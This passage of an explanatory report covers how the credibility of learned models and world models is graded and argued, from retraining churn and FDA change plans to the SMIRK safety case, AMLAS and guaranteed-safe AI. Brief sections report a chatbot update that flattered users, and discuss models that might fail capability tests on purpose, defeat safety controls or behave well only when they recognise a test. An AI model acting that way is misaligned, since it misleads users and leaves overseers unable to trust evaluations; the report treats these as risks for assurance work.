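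Official rules on simulation apply to learned simulators, at least in principle. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use virtual tests as evidence if they show that the simulation tools are credible. As adopted in 2022, it calls for code verification, an estimate of numerical error, sensitivity analysis and validation against physical tests. It covers simulation in general and does not appear to set separate criteria for simulators trained on data. A manufacturer could validate a learned simulator against a test track, as the rules require, but would struggle to estimate its numerical error. The rules would also have to address driving software that was trained inside the simulator and may have adapted to its flaws.

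### What a validation grade has to state

For a world model, stating the context of use means giving four details beside the validation grade.

| Detail | Why the grade depends on it | Example: the Veo robot study |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Each policy reaches different states, and a planner seeks out errors | Eight versions of one family of policies, with no search inside the model |
| Horizon | Errors can grow with every step | Eight seconds |
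| Quantity predicted | A model can rank policies well and still misjudge their success rates | The order of the policies |
| Conditions | Agreement may not extend to new objects or places | Five tabletop tasks, with some tests of new cloths, toys and objects |

On this evidence, an assessor could give the Veo model a fairly high grade for ranking similar policies on short tabletop tasks, a lower grade for predicting success rates, and no grade for tasks that last a minute. When a planner uses the world model, the planner is part of the conditions of use. A developer who lengthens the planner's search from 11 rounds to 60 would therefore have to repeat the comparison with reality, even if the world model had not changed.

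## Keeping a rating valid after retraining

Retraining a world model can change every prediction an assessor has checked, and lengthening a planner's search changes how the planner uses the model. A maturity profile therefore applies to one set of weights, the datasets behind its evidence, and one context of use. If the pump company retrains its network on this summer's records, the profile it received in the spring does not apply to the new network.

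Simulation developers have a milder form of this problem. Suppose an engineer corrects the formula for bearing friction in a pump simulation. The module that calculates water flow has not changed, so its convergence tests still hold. The engineer has to rerun the cases in which friction affects the temperature, and can usually tell from the code which cases those are.

In a neural network, most weights affect most predictions, so retraining on a new record can change predictions for other inputs. This happens even in a model with one parameter. The least-squares fit of y = θx to the records (1, 2) and (3, 5) is θ = 1.7. Adding a third record, (2, 5), raises θ to 27/14, or about 1.93. The prediction at x = 3, where the true value is 5, gets worse, moving from 5.1 to 5.8. Every other prediction changes too, except the one at x = 0.

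### Prediction churn and regressions

Prediction churn is the share of cases on which two versions of a model make different predictions. A regression is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the company tests two versions of a network that predicts whether a pump will overheat in the next hour, using the same 10,000 hours for both. Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 percent, but 2 percent of the hours are regressions.

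| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 |

The new version corrects 300 errors and makes 200 new ones, so half of its 400 errors are regressions. Because there are only two possible answers, the versions disagree only on the 500 cases where one is right and the other is wrong, which makes the churn 5 percent.

Regressions do the most harm when they cluster. Suppose 500 of the hours come from desert sites, where the old version was right 480 times. If 150 of the regressions and 5 of the corrections are at those sites, the new version is right 335 times there, and accuracy drops from 96 to 67 percent. The operators there may have learned to rely on the old version, and they can't tell from the overall score that they should stop.

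Retraining the old recipe with a new seed also changes some answers, so a developer should measure that churn too. If it is 4 percent, most of the 5 percent churn after the update is probably due to chance, though the regressions affect operators just the same.

Churn is the share of cases on which two versions of a model disagree. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer can do it on live inputs before releasing an update. If two versions disagree on 1 percent of cases, their accuracies over all the cases can differ by at most 1 percentage point. Low churn therefore lets an assessor keep much of the old evidence about average accuracy. But with 1 percent churn, the new version could still be wrong on every case in a critical region that holds less than 1 percent of the cases.

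### Which evidence survives an update

The table shows what a developer would have to do after five kinds of change, assuming the old evidence was sound. The entries are judgements and don't come from a published scheme. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the existing weights, usually on a smaller dataset. Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32, so that the model runs faster.

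| Element | Fine-tuning | Retraining on the same data | Retraining with new data | Quantization | New context of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Extend | Keep | Extend | Keep | Repeat coverage and representativeness |
| Domain awareness | Keep built-in laws, repeat the rest | Keep built-in laws, repeat the rest | Keep built-in laws, repeat the rest | Recheck built-in laws | Repeat |
| Code verification | Extend to the fine-tuning code | Keep | Keep | Repeat for the inference code | Keep |
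| Solution verification | Repeat | Keep | Extend | Measure the change in output | Repeat for the new quantity |
| Validation | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Measure the change in output | Repeat |
| Uncertainty quantification | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Widen the intervals | Repeat |

Learning curves and the spread between seeds describe a training recipe, so they still apply when the developer runs the same recipe again. Validation results apply only to the weights that were tested. As the ResNet-50 copies showed, a retrained model can match its predecessor's ordinary score and still do much worse on a stress test, so the old stress-test results don't apply to it.

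Fine-tuning may make a network worse in conditions that the new records leave out, even though it looks gentler than full retraining because it starts from weights that someone has already tested. A company that fine-tunes on desert records and then tests only in the desert would not find out whether the network had become worse for its pumps in basements.

Quantization is the easiest change to check, because the original model can serve as the reference. Suppose the company's intervals extend 3.2 degrees either side of the prediction, and rounding the weights moves no prediction by more than 0.3 degrees. Intervals extending 3.5 degrees either side of the new predictions will then contain the true temperature at least as often as before. The company still has to check the critical regions for larger shifts, because rounding may change the predictions for a few unusual inputs there by more.

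Some tests take much less work to repeat than others. After retraining, the company can run the new network on stored validation records in minutes. A developer who retrains a world model used to rank robot policies can reuse results from earlier trials on real robots, because they don't depend on the world model. But if a planner uses the world model to choose the robot's actions, retraining changes what the robot does, so the old trials no longer show how it will perform.

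A change of context can invalidate evidence even when the model stays the same. The Crater formula had not changed when it was applied to the foam that hit Columbia, but the evidence for it came from small pieces of ice.

### Approving updates in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, which makes frequent retraining slow. A law passed in 2022 lets the FDA approve specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for an AI device should contain. These plans are separate from the agency's seven-step assessment for models used in drug applications.

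| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes, how often it will make them, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether every device will get the same update |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together |

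The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up. If the criteria allow a loss of 1 point from one version to the next, ten updates could each pass and together lose 10 points. If a version misses its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

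*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), a presentation by FDA staff, describes a hypothetical camera system that highlights possible cancers with the help of an imaging drug. The system's change control plan allows retraining for speed as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the system, makes it 20 percent faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, and can release it without a new submission. A version for a different dose of the drug would need a new submission, because the plan did not include that change. Selling a version that departs from the plan is generally illegal.

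Plans can cover retraining on new data of the same kind, new makes of scanner, or a subgroup of the authorised patients for whom more data have become available. The device has to keep its intended use. The FDA also considers most changes to the conditions a device is used for too difficult to assess in advance.

The agency does not intend to review again the changes that a manufacturer makes under its plan. Independent reviewers examine the tests and pass marks, but usually only the manufacturer sees a new version's results before release. PCMM's top level calls for independent reviewers to examine the evidence, so an assessor could reasonably give such a version a lower validation grade than the original device.

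The FDA first issued the final guidance in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is dated August 2025. Regulators elsewhere may follow, since RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised its own document on these plans.

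Few devices have a plan, though the counts conflict.

| Source | Period | Devices with a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* | 2023–2025 | 43 of 794 | 5.4% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 2024 | 28 of 168 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* | 2025 | 30 of 295 | 10% |
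| Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) | April–June 2026 | 12 of 86 | 14% |

The single-year counts for 2024 and 2025 add up to 58 plans, more than the 43 in the three-year count, probably because the researchers used different definitions or search methods. By any of these counts, at least five in six AI devices have no plan.

### An update to a lung diagnosis tool

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes the tool.

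On the same 300 patients, version 1 made 222 correct diagnoses and version 2 made 228. The versions disagreed on 10 patients, so the net gain of six means that version 2 corrected eight errors and made two new ones. The published confidence intervals imply that one of the new errors was a missed case of the disease.

If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11 percent of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance. The researchers report a p-value of 1.00, but their test appears to compare how often each version diagnosed the disease, which was 63 times for both, rather than how often each was right.

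Version 2 uses version 1 when a patient's lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. The update could therefore change the diagnoses of only the other 271.

The acceptance criterion was lenient. Version 2 passed if the data ruled out a loss of 10 percentage points or more in sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the tool finds. Version 1's sensitivity was only 41 percent, so a version that found noticeably fewer of these patients could have passed.

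### Keeping the weights and widening the use

A developer can also avoid the problem by retraining less often. The two strategies of Aldieri and colleagues, widening the permitted use as test sets grow and rejecting unfamiliar cases with a safety layer, are simplest while the weights stay fixed, because each new test set adds to the evidence from earlier ones. After retraining, the earlier results describe a model that is no longer in use, so the developer has to rerun all the old tests before widening the permitted use. Retraining can also change which cases the safety layer rejects. Once the pump company adds desert records to the training data, a layer that compares new cases with those data will stop rejecting desert pumps, even if nobody has checked the predictions there.

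Aldieri and colleagues also want the error to stay below a stated limit at every tested point. With a limit of 3 degrees, an update that lowers the average error from 1.2 to 1.0 degrees would still fail if it were off by 4 degrees at a single tested hour. This rule catches regressions that an average hides. It also gets harder to pass as the test set grows, which gives developers a reason to test less.

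### Ratings that expire

A rating can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the model's surroundings can change. Booking.com's scheme has teams repeat their live experiment after six months, and Uber's safety score counts only evaluations from the last 30 days. A rating could also expire after an event, such as a change of thermometer supplier or an alarm from monitoring tests like those in Google's rubric. Whether a rating expires after a set time or after an event, it has to list the exact versions it covers. Staib, Williams and Wyn (2023), in *Applying GAMP® Concepts to Machine Learning*, advise drug and device makers to control changes to code, data and models together, and to update verification and validation as a system's outputs change.

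Monitoring can reveal a decline sooner when someone can check more predictions. Suppose the company rated its overheating network at 95 percent accuracy and checks 200 predictions a week. The weekly score will vary by about 1.5 points by chance, so a real drop to 93 percent would be hard to notice. Over four weeks, the chance variation falls to about 0.8 points, which makes the drop noticeable. For a critical region with only four records in total, waiting for enough new ones would take too long, so the company would need a test stand.

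The correct answers may also arrive late or never. Confirming Fibresolve's diagnoses required surgical tissue from 95 percent of the patients in the study, and a hospital will not operate on patients just to monitor software. It can still watch for changes in the inputs and in how often the tool diagnoses the disease.

Software can recalculate part of a maturity profile after every retraining by rerunning the stored tests, measuring churn, listing the regressions and counting the records in each critical region. A person still has to judge whether those are the right regions and check whether operators have started to use the predictions for a new purpose. Under a cautious rule, software could lower or suspend a grade, but only a person could raise it.

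Monitoring is less settled for devices that generate text or images. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate and monitor them, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments.

### When the check becomes the target

An automatic check makes it easy to score many versions and release the best. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 95 percent, and scores them all on 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 96.3 percent by luck. Versions of one network share many errors, which reduces this effect, but it recurs with every update scored on the same cases.

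The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to keep test data away from the people developing the model, and asks those who reuse a test set how they will avoid learning too much about it. But scoring both versions of Fibresolve on the same patients made it possible to count regressions, which separate groups of patients would not have allowed. A developer could keep an old test set for finding regressions and collect new cases to estimate accuracy.

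Training can also optimise the quantity that the release test measures. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and by its own account added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them whatever they say. The released model validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

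OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination, so changes should be assessed together as well as individually. User approval was both a training signal and part of the evidence for release, so a good result in the user trial was weak evidence that the update was safe. An assessor who regrades a retrained model should ask which tests resemble the training signal and how many versions the developer scored before choosing this one.

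## Maturity scores and assurance arguments

If an assessor had graded the evidence for the GPT-4o update on a maturity scale, the user trial would have earned credit because OpenAI ran one. The trial's weakness was that training had also rewarded user approval, and a maturity profile has nowhere to record that objection. An assurance argument states a claim, sets out the evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim, so a reader can raise the objection by disputing the explanation. When the claim is that a system is safe, engineers call the argument a safety case.

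### An argument for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects images that don't resemble the training data. If a pedestrian still seems likely, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

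| Part of the argument | Purpose | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what should be true | SMIRK brakes if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian |
| Context | Limits where the claim applies | A rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian |
| Strategy | Splits the claim into smaller ones | Treat missed pedestrians separately from braking for other objects |
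| Evidence | Supports the smallest claims | Results on 208,884 simulated images and in 38 simulated scenarios |
| Doubt | Gives a reason the argument could fail | The simulator shows far less variety than a real road |

Safety engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. Claims are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and evidence items are circles, with arrows from each claim to whatever supports it. A diamond marks a claim that still needs support. A reviewer can start at the top and check at each step whether the items below, if all true, would be enough to support the one above.

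A doubt that could defeat the argument may concern the claim, the evidence, or the link between them. A test in which SMIRK failed to brake would cast doubt on the claim, and wrong labels on the test images would cast doubt on the evidence. The link is in doubt because SMIRK's test images come from the same simulator as its training images, so even perfect results would be weak evidence of how it performs on a real road. Doubts about the link are easy to miss because they can exist even when every number in the test report is correct.

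SMIRK's results show how much depends on someone raising the right doubt. Two of its requirements limit how often it may miss a pedestrian and how often it may detect one that isn't there.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

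SMIRK breaks the second limit without the filter. Adding the filter brings it within both limits but makes it miss about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

SMIRK must also detect pedestrians whatever their appearance. The verification set had about 67,600 images each of men and women. The detector alone missed 54 of the men and 74 of the women. With the filter, it missed 2,600 of the men (3.8 percent) and 87 of the women (0.13 percent). The men's rate is under 7 percent, so it breaks no numerical limit, but the difference is a good reason to doubt the claim about appearance. The team's log of known weaknesses lists partly hidden pedestrians and distant children, but not this difference.

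### The same detector as a maturity profile

An assessor could also grade SMIRK under Sandia's adapted elements. These grades are illustrative.

| Element | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data representation | 2 | The team declared an operating domain, tested the data automatically and reported results by group |
| Domain awareness | 1 | Simple rules reject impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian |
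| Code verification | 1 | The team reviewed the code that generates the data and published the software |
| Solution verification | 0 | The results describe one trained detector |
| Validation | 2 for use in the simulator, 0 for real roads | The team ran varied scenarios, all of them simulated |
| Uncertainty quantification | 1 | The filter flags unfamiliar images |

A manager can read this profile in a minute and see the dependence on a single trained detector and the lack of any test on a real road. But the problem with men is not visible in the profile, even though the team gets credit in the first row for reporting results by group, which is where the problem appears.

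The profile also doesn't show what the scenarios tested. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left about one second to stop. Both scenarios counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start braking. A reader of the argument can compare the claim with the test and notice that braking is a weaker requirement than avoiding a collision.

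### AMLAS, stage by stage

SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work into six stages in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a ready-made argument pattern with evidence from that stage. The completed patterns together form the safety case for the learned component.

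In the first stage, scoping, the developer takes the safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole system and decides which of them the learned component must meet. These requirements can be less strict if a driver or a second sensor can catch the component's mistakes. For SMIRK, a driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but can do almost nothing if it brakes for no reason. At this stage of AMLAS, the developer assumes that the hazard analysis is correct and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole vehicle.

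The second stage turns those requirements into measurable properties of a model. "Identify pedestrians in their correct position" might become a rule that the box drawn around a person is at most 10 percent larger than necessary. The developer also has to consider which errors matter. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than reading it as 70, although both count as one mistake in an accuracy score. A complete assurance argument can still rest on a weakly justified number. SMIRK's team took its 93 percent accuracy requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then judged from its own tests that the number was suitable.

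The third stage covers data. The developer writes requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, then prepares three datasets for development, internal testing and verification. The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail and hide those data from the developers. SMIRK's team included simulated children only in the verification set, so the detector was not trained or internally tested on them.

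In the fourth stage, the developer trains several candidate models, records the reason for each choice, and picks the model that best balances the requirements on the internal test data. In the fifth stage, verification, every safety requirement needs at least one test or formal proof, and more critical components should have more independent checkers. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof has to be relevant to the conditions in which the system will be used. A proof that tiny changes to each pixel won't change a network's answer is little evidence of how well the network will handle rain.

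The sixth stage puts the model into the system. The developer tests the two together, monitors whether the assumptions still hold, and plans what the system will do when the model is wrong. In one AMLAS example, a detector is required to be 80 percent accurate but cannot achieve that on every frame, so the system goes by the majority over several frames. Suppose a detector is right in 80 percent of single frames and its errors are independent. The majority over five frames would then be right with probability

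10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The detector would get no credit for this design in a maturity profile. But consecutive frames look alike, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and a reviewer should raise that doubt before accepting the 94 percent.

AMLAS leaves some claims for others to support. For example, its verification pattern includes the claim that the test platform is close enough to the real one but does not develop it further. This may be the most important claim for a system tested only in simulation. AMLAS also repeatedly calls for "sufficient" evidence without specifying an amount, so the developer and reviewer must judge how much is enough.

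AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error, using a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and unsafe zones. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses of the original method in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

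### Objectives that grow with criticality

Aviation uses something between a score and an argument. Regulators accept a list of objectives that a developer must meet, and the list gets longer as the consequences of failure get worse. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a developer must meet 26 objectives if a failure would have minor effects and 71 if it could be catastrophic. More of the checks must also be independent as the consequences get worse.

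Maturity levels and met objectives are both easy to count. In aviation, the severity of a possible failure determines the objectives before the assessment, whereas a PCMM project team sets its required grades afterward, when it knows which ones would be convenient.

DO-178C is a poor fit for learned components. For critical software, it calls for developers to trace code back to requirements, and nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed an alternative called learning assurance. Developers would have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the model will work on new inputs within its operating domain. EASA's concept paper on this approach also ties its objectives to criticality.

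These objectives are not yet binding. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act, and comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and a second one will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 and ED-324.

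*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report, advises the US Federal Aviation Administration on what evidence to ask for. It defines evidence as a product of the development process together with a statement of fact that someone can check. For example, SMIRK's test logs would count as evidence only when paired with a statement such as "the system missed 3.2 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres". This definition brings an objective closer to an argument, because the developer has to say what each document confirms.

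Agogino and colleagues also want evidence of performance at three points: during development, after training, and after engineers convert the model into the program that will run on the aircraft. The final check would catch errors introduced by quantization. But the report leaves the question of how much evidence is enough at each level of criticality to a later revision. It focuses on networks that don't change after training, so it offers little help with a system that continues to learn in flight.

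### How each form goes wrong

Scores are quick to read and easy to compare. A manager responsible for 40 models can look through their profiles in an afternoon, but could not read 40 safety cases in that time. SMIRK's safety case has 34 separate items, even though its operating domain is very narrow.

The grades are only as reliable as the information behind them. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) compared five approaches to simulation credibility, including PCMM and NASA's standard, and found that all five rely largely on what developers report about their own work. There are few ways to check these reports, which is a serious weakness when the model comes from a supplier. The paper also points out that a system built from credible models may not be credible itself, because acceptable errors in the parts can add up. In SMIRK, for example, the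 detector rarely missed men and the filter rejected every simple shape it was meant to reject, and the problem appeared only when the two worked together.

Scores also encourage work that raises the score even if it doesn't improve the system. Under the levels suggested earlier for solution verification, SMIRK's team could move towards level 1 by training two more detectors and reporting the spread in results across all three. The grade would improve even if the filter rejected men just as often with each detector. Companies' readiness rubrics have the same weakness when they reward running a test whatever its result.

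An assurance argument can be persuasive and still be wrong. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, and a tidy diagram can make their work look more thorough than it was. One remedy is to have someone else write down the doubts.

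Some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. They found little evidence that any of the methods would be trustworthy in practice, because proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled test.

Averaging or multiplying confidence scores can mislead. Suppose a claim depends on ten smaller claims, nine with a confidence of 0.95 and one with no evidence, which scores 0. The average is about 0.86, even though one claim is unsupported. Multiplying the scores gives 0, which reveals the problem, but the product also depends on how finely the developer divided the argument. If the claims are independent, ten at 0.95 give 0.60, while the same content stated as five claims at 0.95 gives 0.77.

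No published study appears to have given reviewers the same evidence as both a maturity score and an assurance argument and counted the flaws they found. SMIRK is not much help here, because three of its developers judged whether two of the final tests had passed. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model that reads eye scans appeared to make 30 percent fewer errors when three specialists settled the correct diagnoses by discussion rather than by majority vote. The model had not changed, so the way experts combine their judgements can alter the verdict, and this probably applies to panels that grade evidence too.

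A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group of engineers SMIRK's maturity profile and another its safety case, let both consult the full results, and count how many in each group noticed the men SMIRK missed.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI models have also begun to adopt safety cases. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and then to release.

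The arguments differ from SMIRK's because the context is much harder to state. SMIRK's operating domain fits in one sentence, but people use a general-purpose model for tasks that nobody listed in advance, so developers tend to make claims about particular severe harms. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it would not cause one even though it could, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe.

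An argument from inability rests on tests in which the model fails at dangerous tasks. The main doubt is whether the model would have succeeded with better prompting or tools, or whether it failed on purpose. An argument from control rests on attempts to defeat the safeguards. If 100 attacks all fail, the success rate for similar attacks could still be about 3 percent, and a capable model might find a kind of attack testers did not try.

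A maturity profile for such a model would show whether the developer had run the tests and who had reviewed them. An inability argument depends on the model having performed as well as it could in those tests, and the profile would be a poor guide to whether it had.

### Grades as evidence inside an argument

An assessor can use a maturity profile within an assurance argument. In AMLAS, it clearly fits under the claim that a simulator represents the real operating environment. PCMM was designed to assess simulations, so its profile could supply part of the evidence for that claim. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that such a simulator may also need its own approval process, much as aviation engineers qualify the software tools they use.

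The argument would then show which grades matter. SMIRK's simulator gives every pedestrian the same radar signature, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed their results. An assessor would probably give the simulated radar a low grade. In the argument, everything SMIRK does starts with a radar detection, so that grade would seriously weaken any claim about real roads, while a low grade for the simulated sky would matter much less.

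A grade can support a claim that work was done, but a claim about accuracy needs a measurement. Suppose the argument requires SMIRK's detection rates for real and simulated pedestrians to differ by no more than 2 percentage points. A careful, independently reviewed comparison might earn level 3 for validation and find a difference of 10 points. The claim would then be false, and the high grade would be a good reason to trust the comparison that showed this.

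Grades could also help a reviewer decide what to read first. Barbedienne and colleagues describe a questionnaire from the French research institute IRT SystemX that sets a minimum score in each of five areas. The minimums depend partly on how critical the simulation is and whether the model will become part of a larger one. A developer could treat each score below the minimum as a doubt to address in the argument. For SMIRK's 0 in solution verification, the doubt would be whether a retrained detector would miss more pedestrians, and the developer could address it by training several more detectors and testing each one with the filter.

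## Whether a maturity profile could certify a world model for guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI replaces most of an assurance argument with a mathematical proof. The proof relies on a world model, so someone still has to show that the model is good enough, and a maturity profile looks like an obvious tool for that.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose pairing an AI system with a world model, a safety specification that states the acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone too weak for dangerous systems, because testers can miss a serious failure and a system might behave well only when it recognises a test.

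Suppose the pump company lets a neural network set the cooling valve every minute, and the specification requires the motor to stay below 90 degrees. For each temperature, load and valve setting, the world model gives the possible temperatures a minute later. The verifier uses it to prove that the network's choices keep the motor below 90 degrees from every permitted starting state. Without a world model, the verifier could only check the network's outputs, for example that the valve setting is always between 0 and 100 percent. But the motor can still burn out despite a valid proof if real pumps heat up faster than the world model allows.

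### A ladder of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues place ways of making a world model on a scale.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
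| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" orders its levels by how much safety each approach would give if implemented successfully. A model's level therefore describes how people made it, not how well it works. A cooling equation that leaves out altitude is at level 3 if experts approve it, but it will still fail on a mountain farm, where a level 1 network trained on mountain pumps might do better. The order still makes sense as a guide to research, because experts can read a causal model and notice a missing term.

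Engineers have written adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt this will work for systems that deal with human users or the economy. Language models could write such models as programs, which would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on the audit, though accuracy would be the main difficulty. Level 4 would take an immense amount of computation. Even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and notes that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct.

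A program can provably follow its rules and still be wrong about the world. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes world models written as code and checked to reproduce their declared rules exactly, so long forecasts add no error of their own. Any remaining error is in the rules or in perception, the step that turns sensor readings into the program's symbols.

### From model error to a safety guarantee

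Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that connects the model's accuracy to safety. Suppose the proof covers n steps, and the chance that the model is wrong at any step is at most ε. If the model is right at every step, the proof applies and the system is safe, so

P(safe) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

Here "wrong" means that the real system does something the model ruled out. The bound also needs ε to hold at each step given that the model has been right so far. A developer who knows only the overall error rate at each step has to use 1 − nε instead. The two bounds are close when nε is small, but for 1,000 steps at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 the second is zero, so it gives no guarantee.

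| Chance per step that the model is wrong | Safety over 10 steps, at least | Safety over 1,000 steps, at least | Independent error-free trials needed to show this error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 3,000,000 |

For the pump, 1,000 steps is about 17 hours. A model that is right 99.9 percent of the time guarantees only a 37 percent chance of getting through them safely. Guaranteeing a 99.9 percent chance requires an error rate of about one in a million per step. Three million one-minute trials without an error would take one pump nearly six years. A hundred pumps could finish in three weeks, but consecutive minutes on the same pump are far from independent. If one error turned up, the company would need about 4.7 million trials in all.

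The 37 percent is a minimum, not a forecast, because many errors do no harm. A pump that cools faster than the model allows is in no danger, so the company could count only errors in the dangerous direction. However, *Towards Safe World Models* also lists faults in observations, memory and the execution of actions, besides errors in the model's dynamics, and ε has to include any of these faults that the proof assumes do not occur.

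The company could skip the world model and test whole runs. About 3,000 independent 17-hour runs without overheating would support the same 99.9 percent directly. That is again about three million minutes of operation, but the minutes within a run no longer have to be independent. The world model is therefore worth the trouble mainly if the evidence for it carries over to untested controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for something like this, arguing that developers could spread the work of verification over many AI systems. This requires ε to hold for whatever actions the next controller chooses. A planner whose search leads it to the model's mistakes, like the one that failed more often the longer it searched, will make ε larger.

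Many world models predict probabilities, so they are seldom simply right or wrong. For these, Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a related bound. Suppose that whenever the real system can move into some set of states with a certain probability, the model gives at least that probability, minus ε, to the corresponding states, and the reverse also holds. Then the probability of any event over k steps differs between the model and reality by at most

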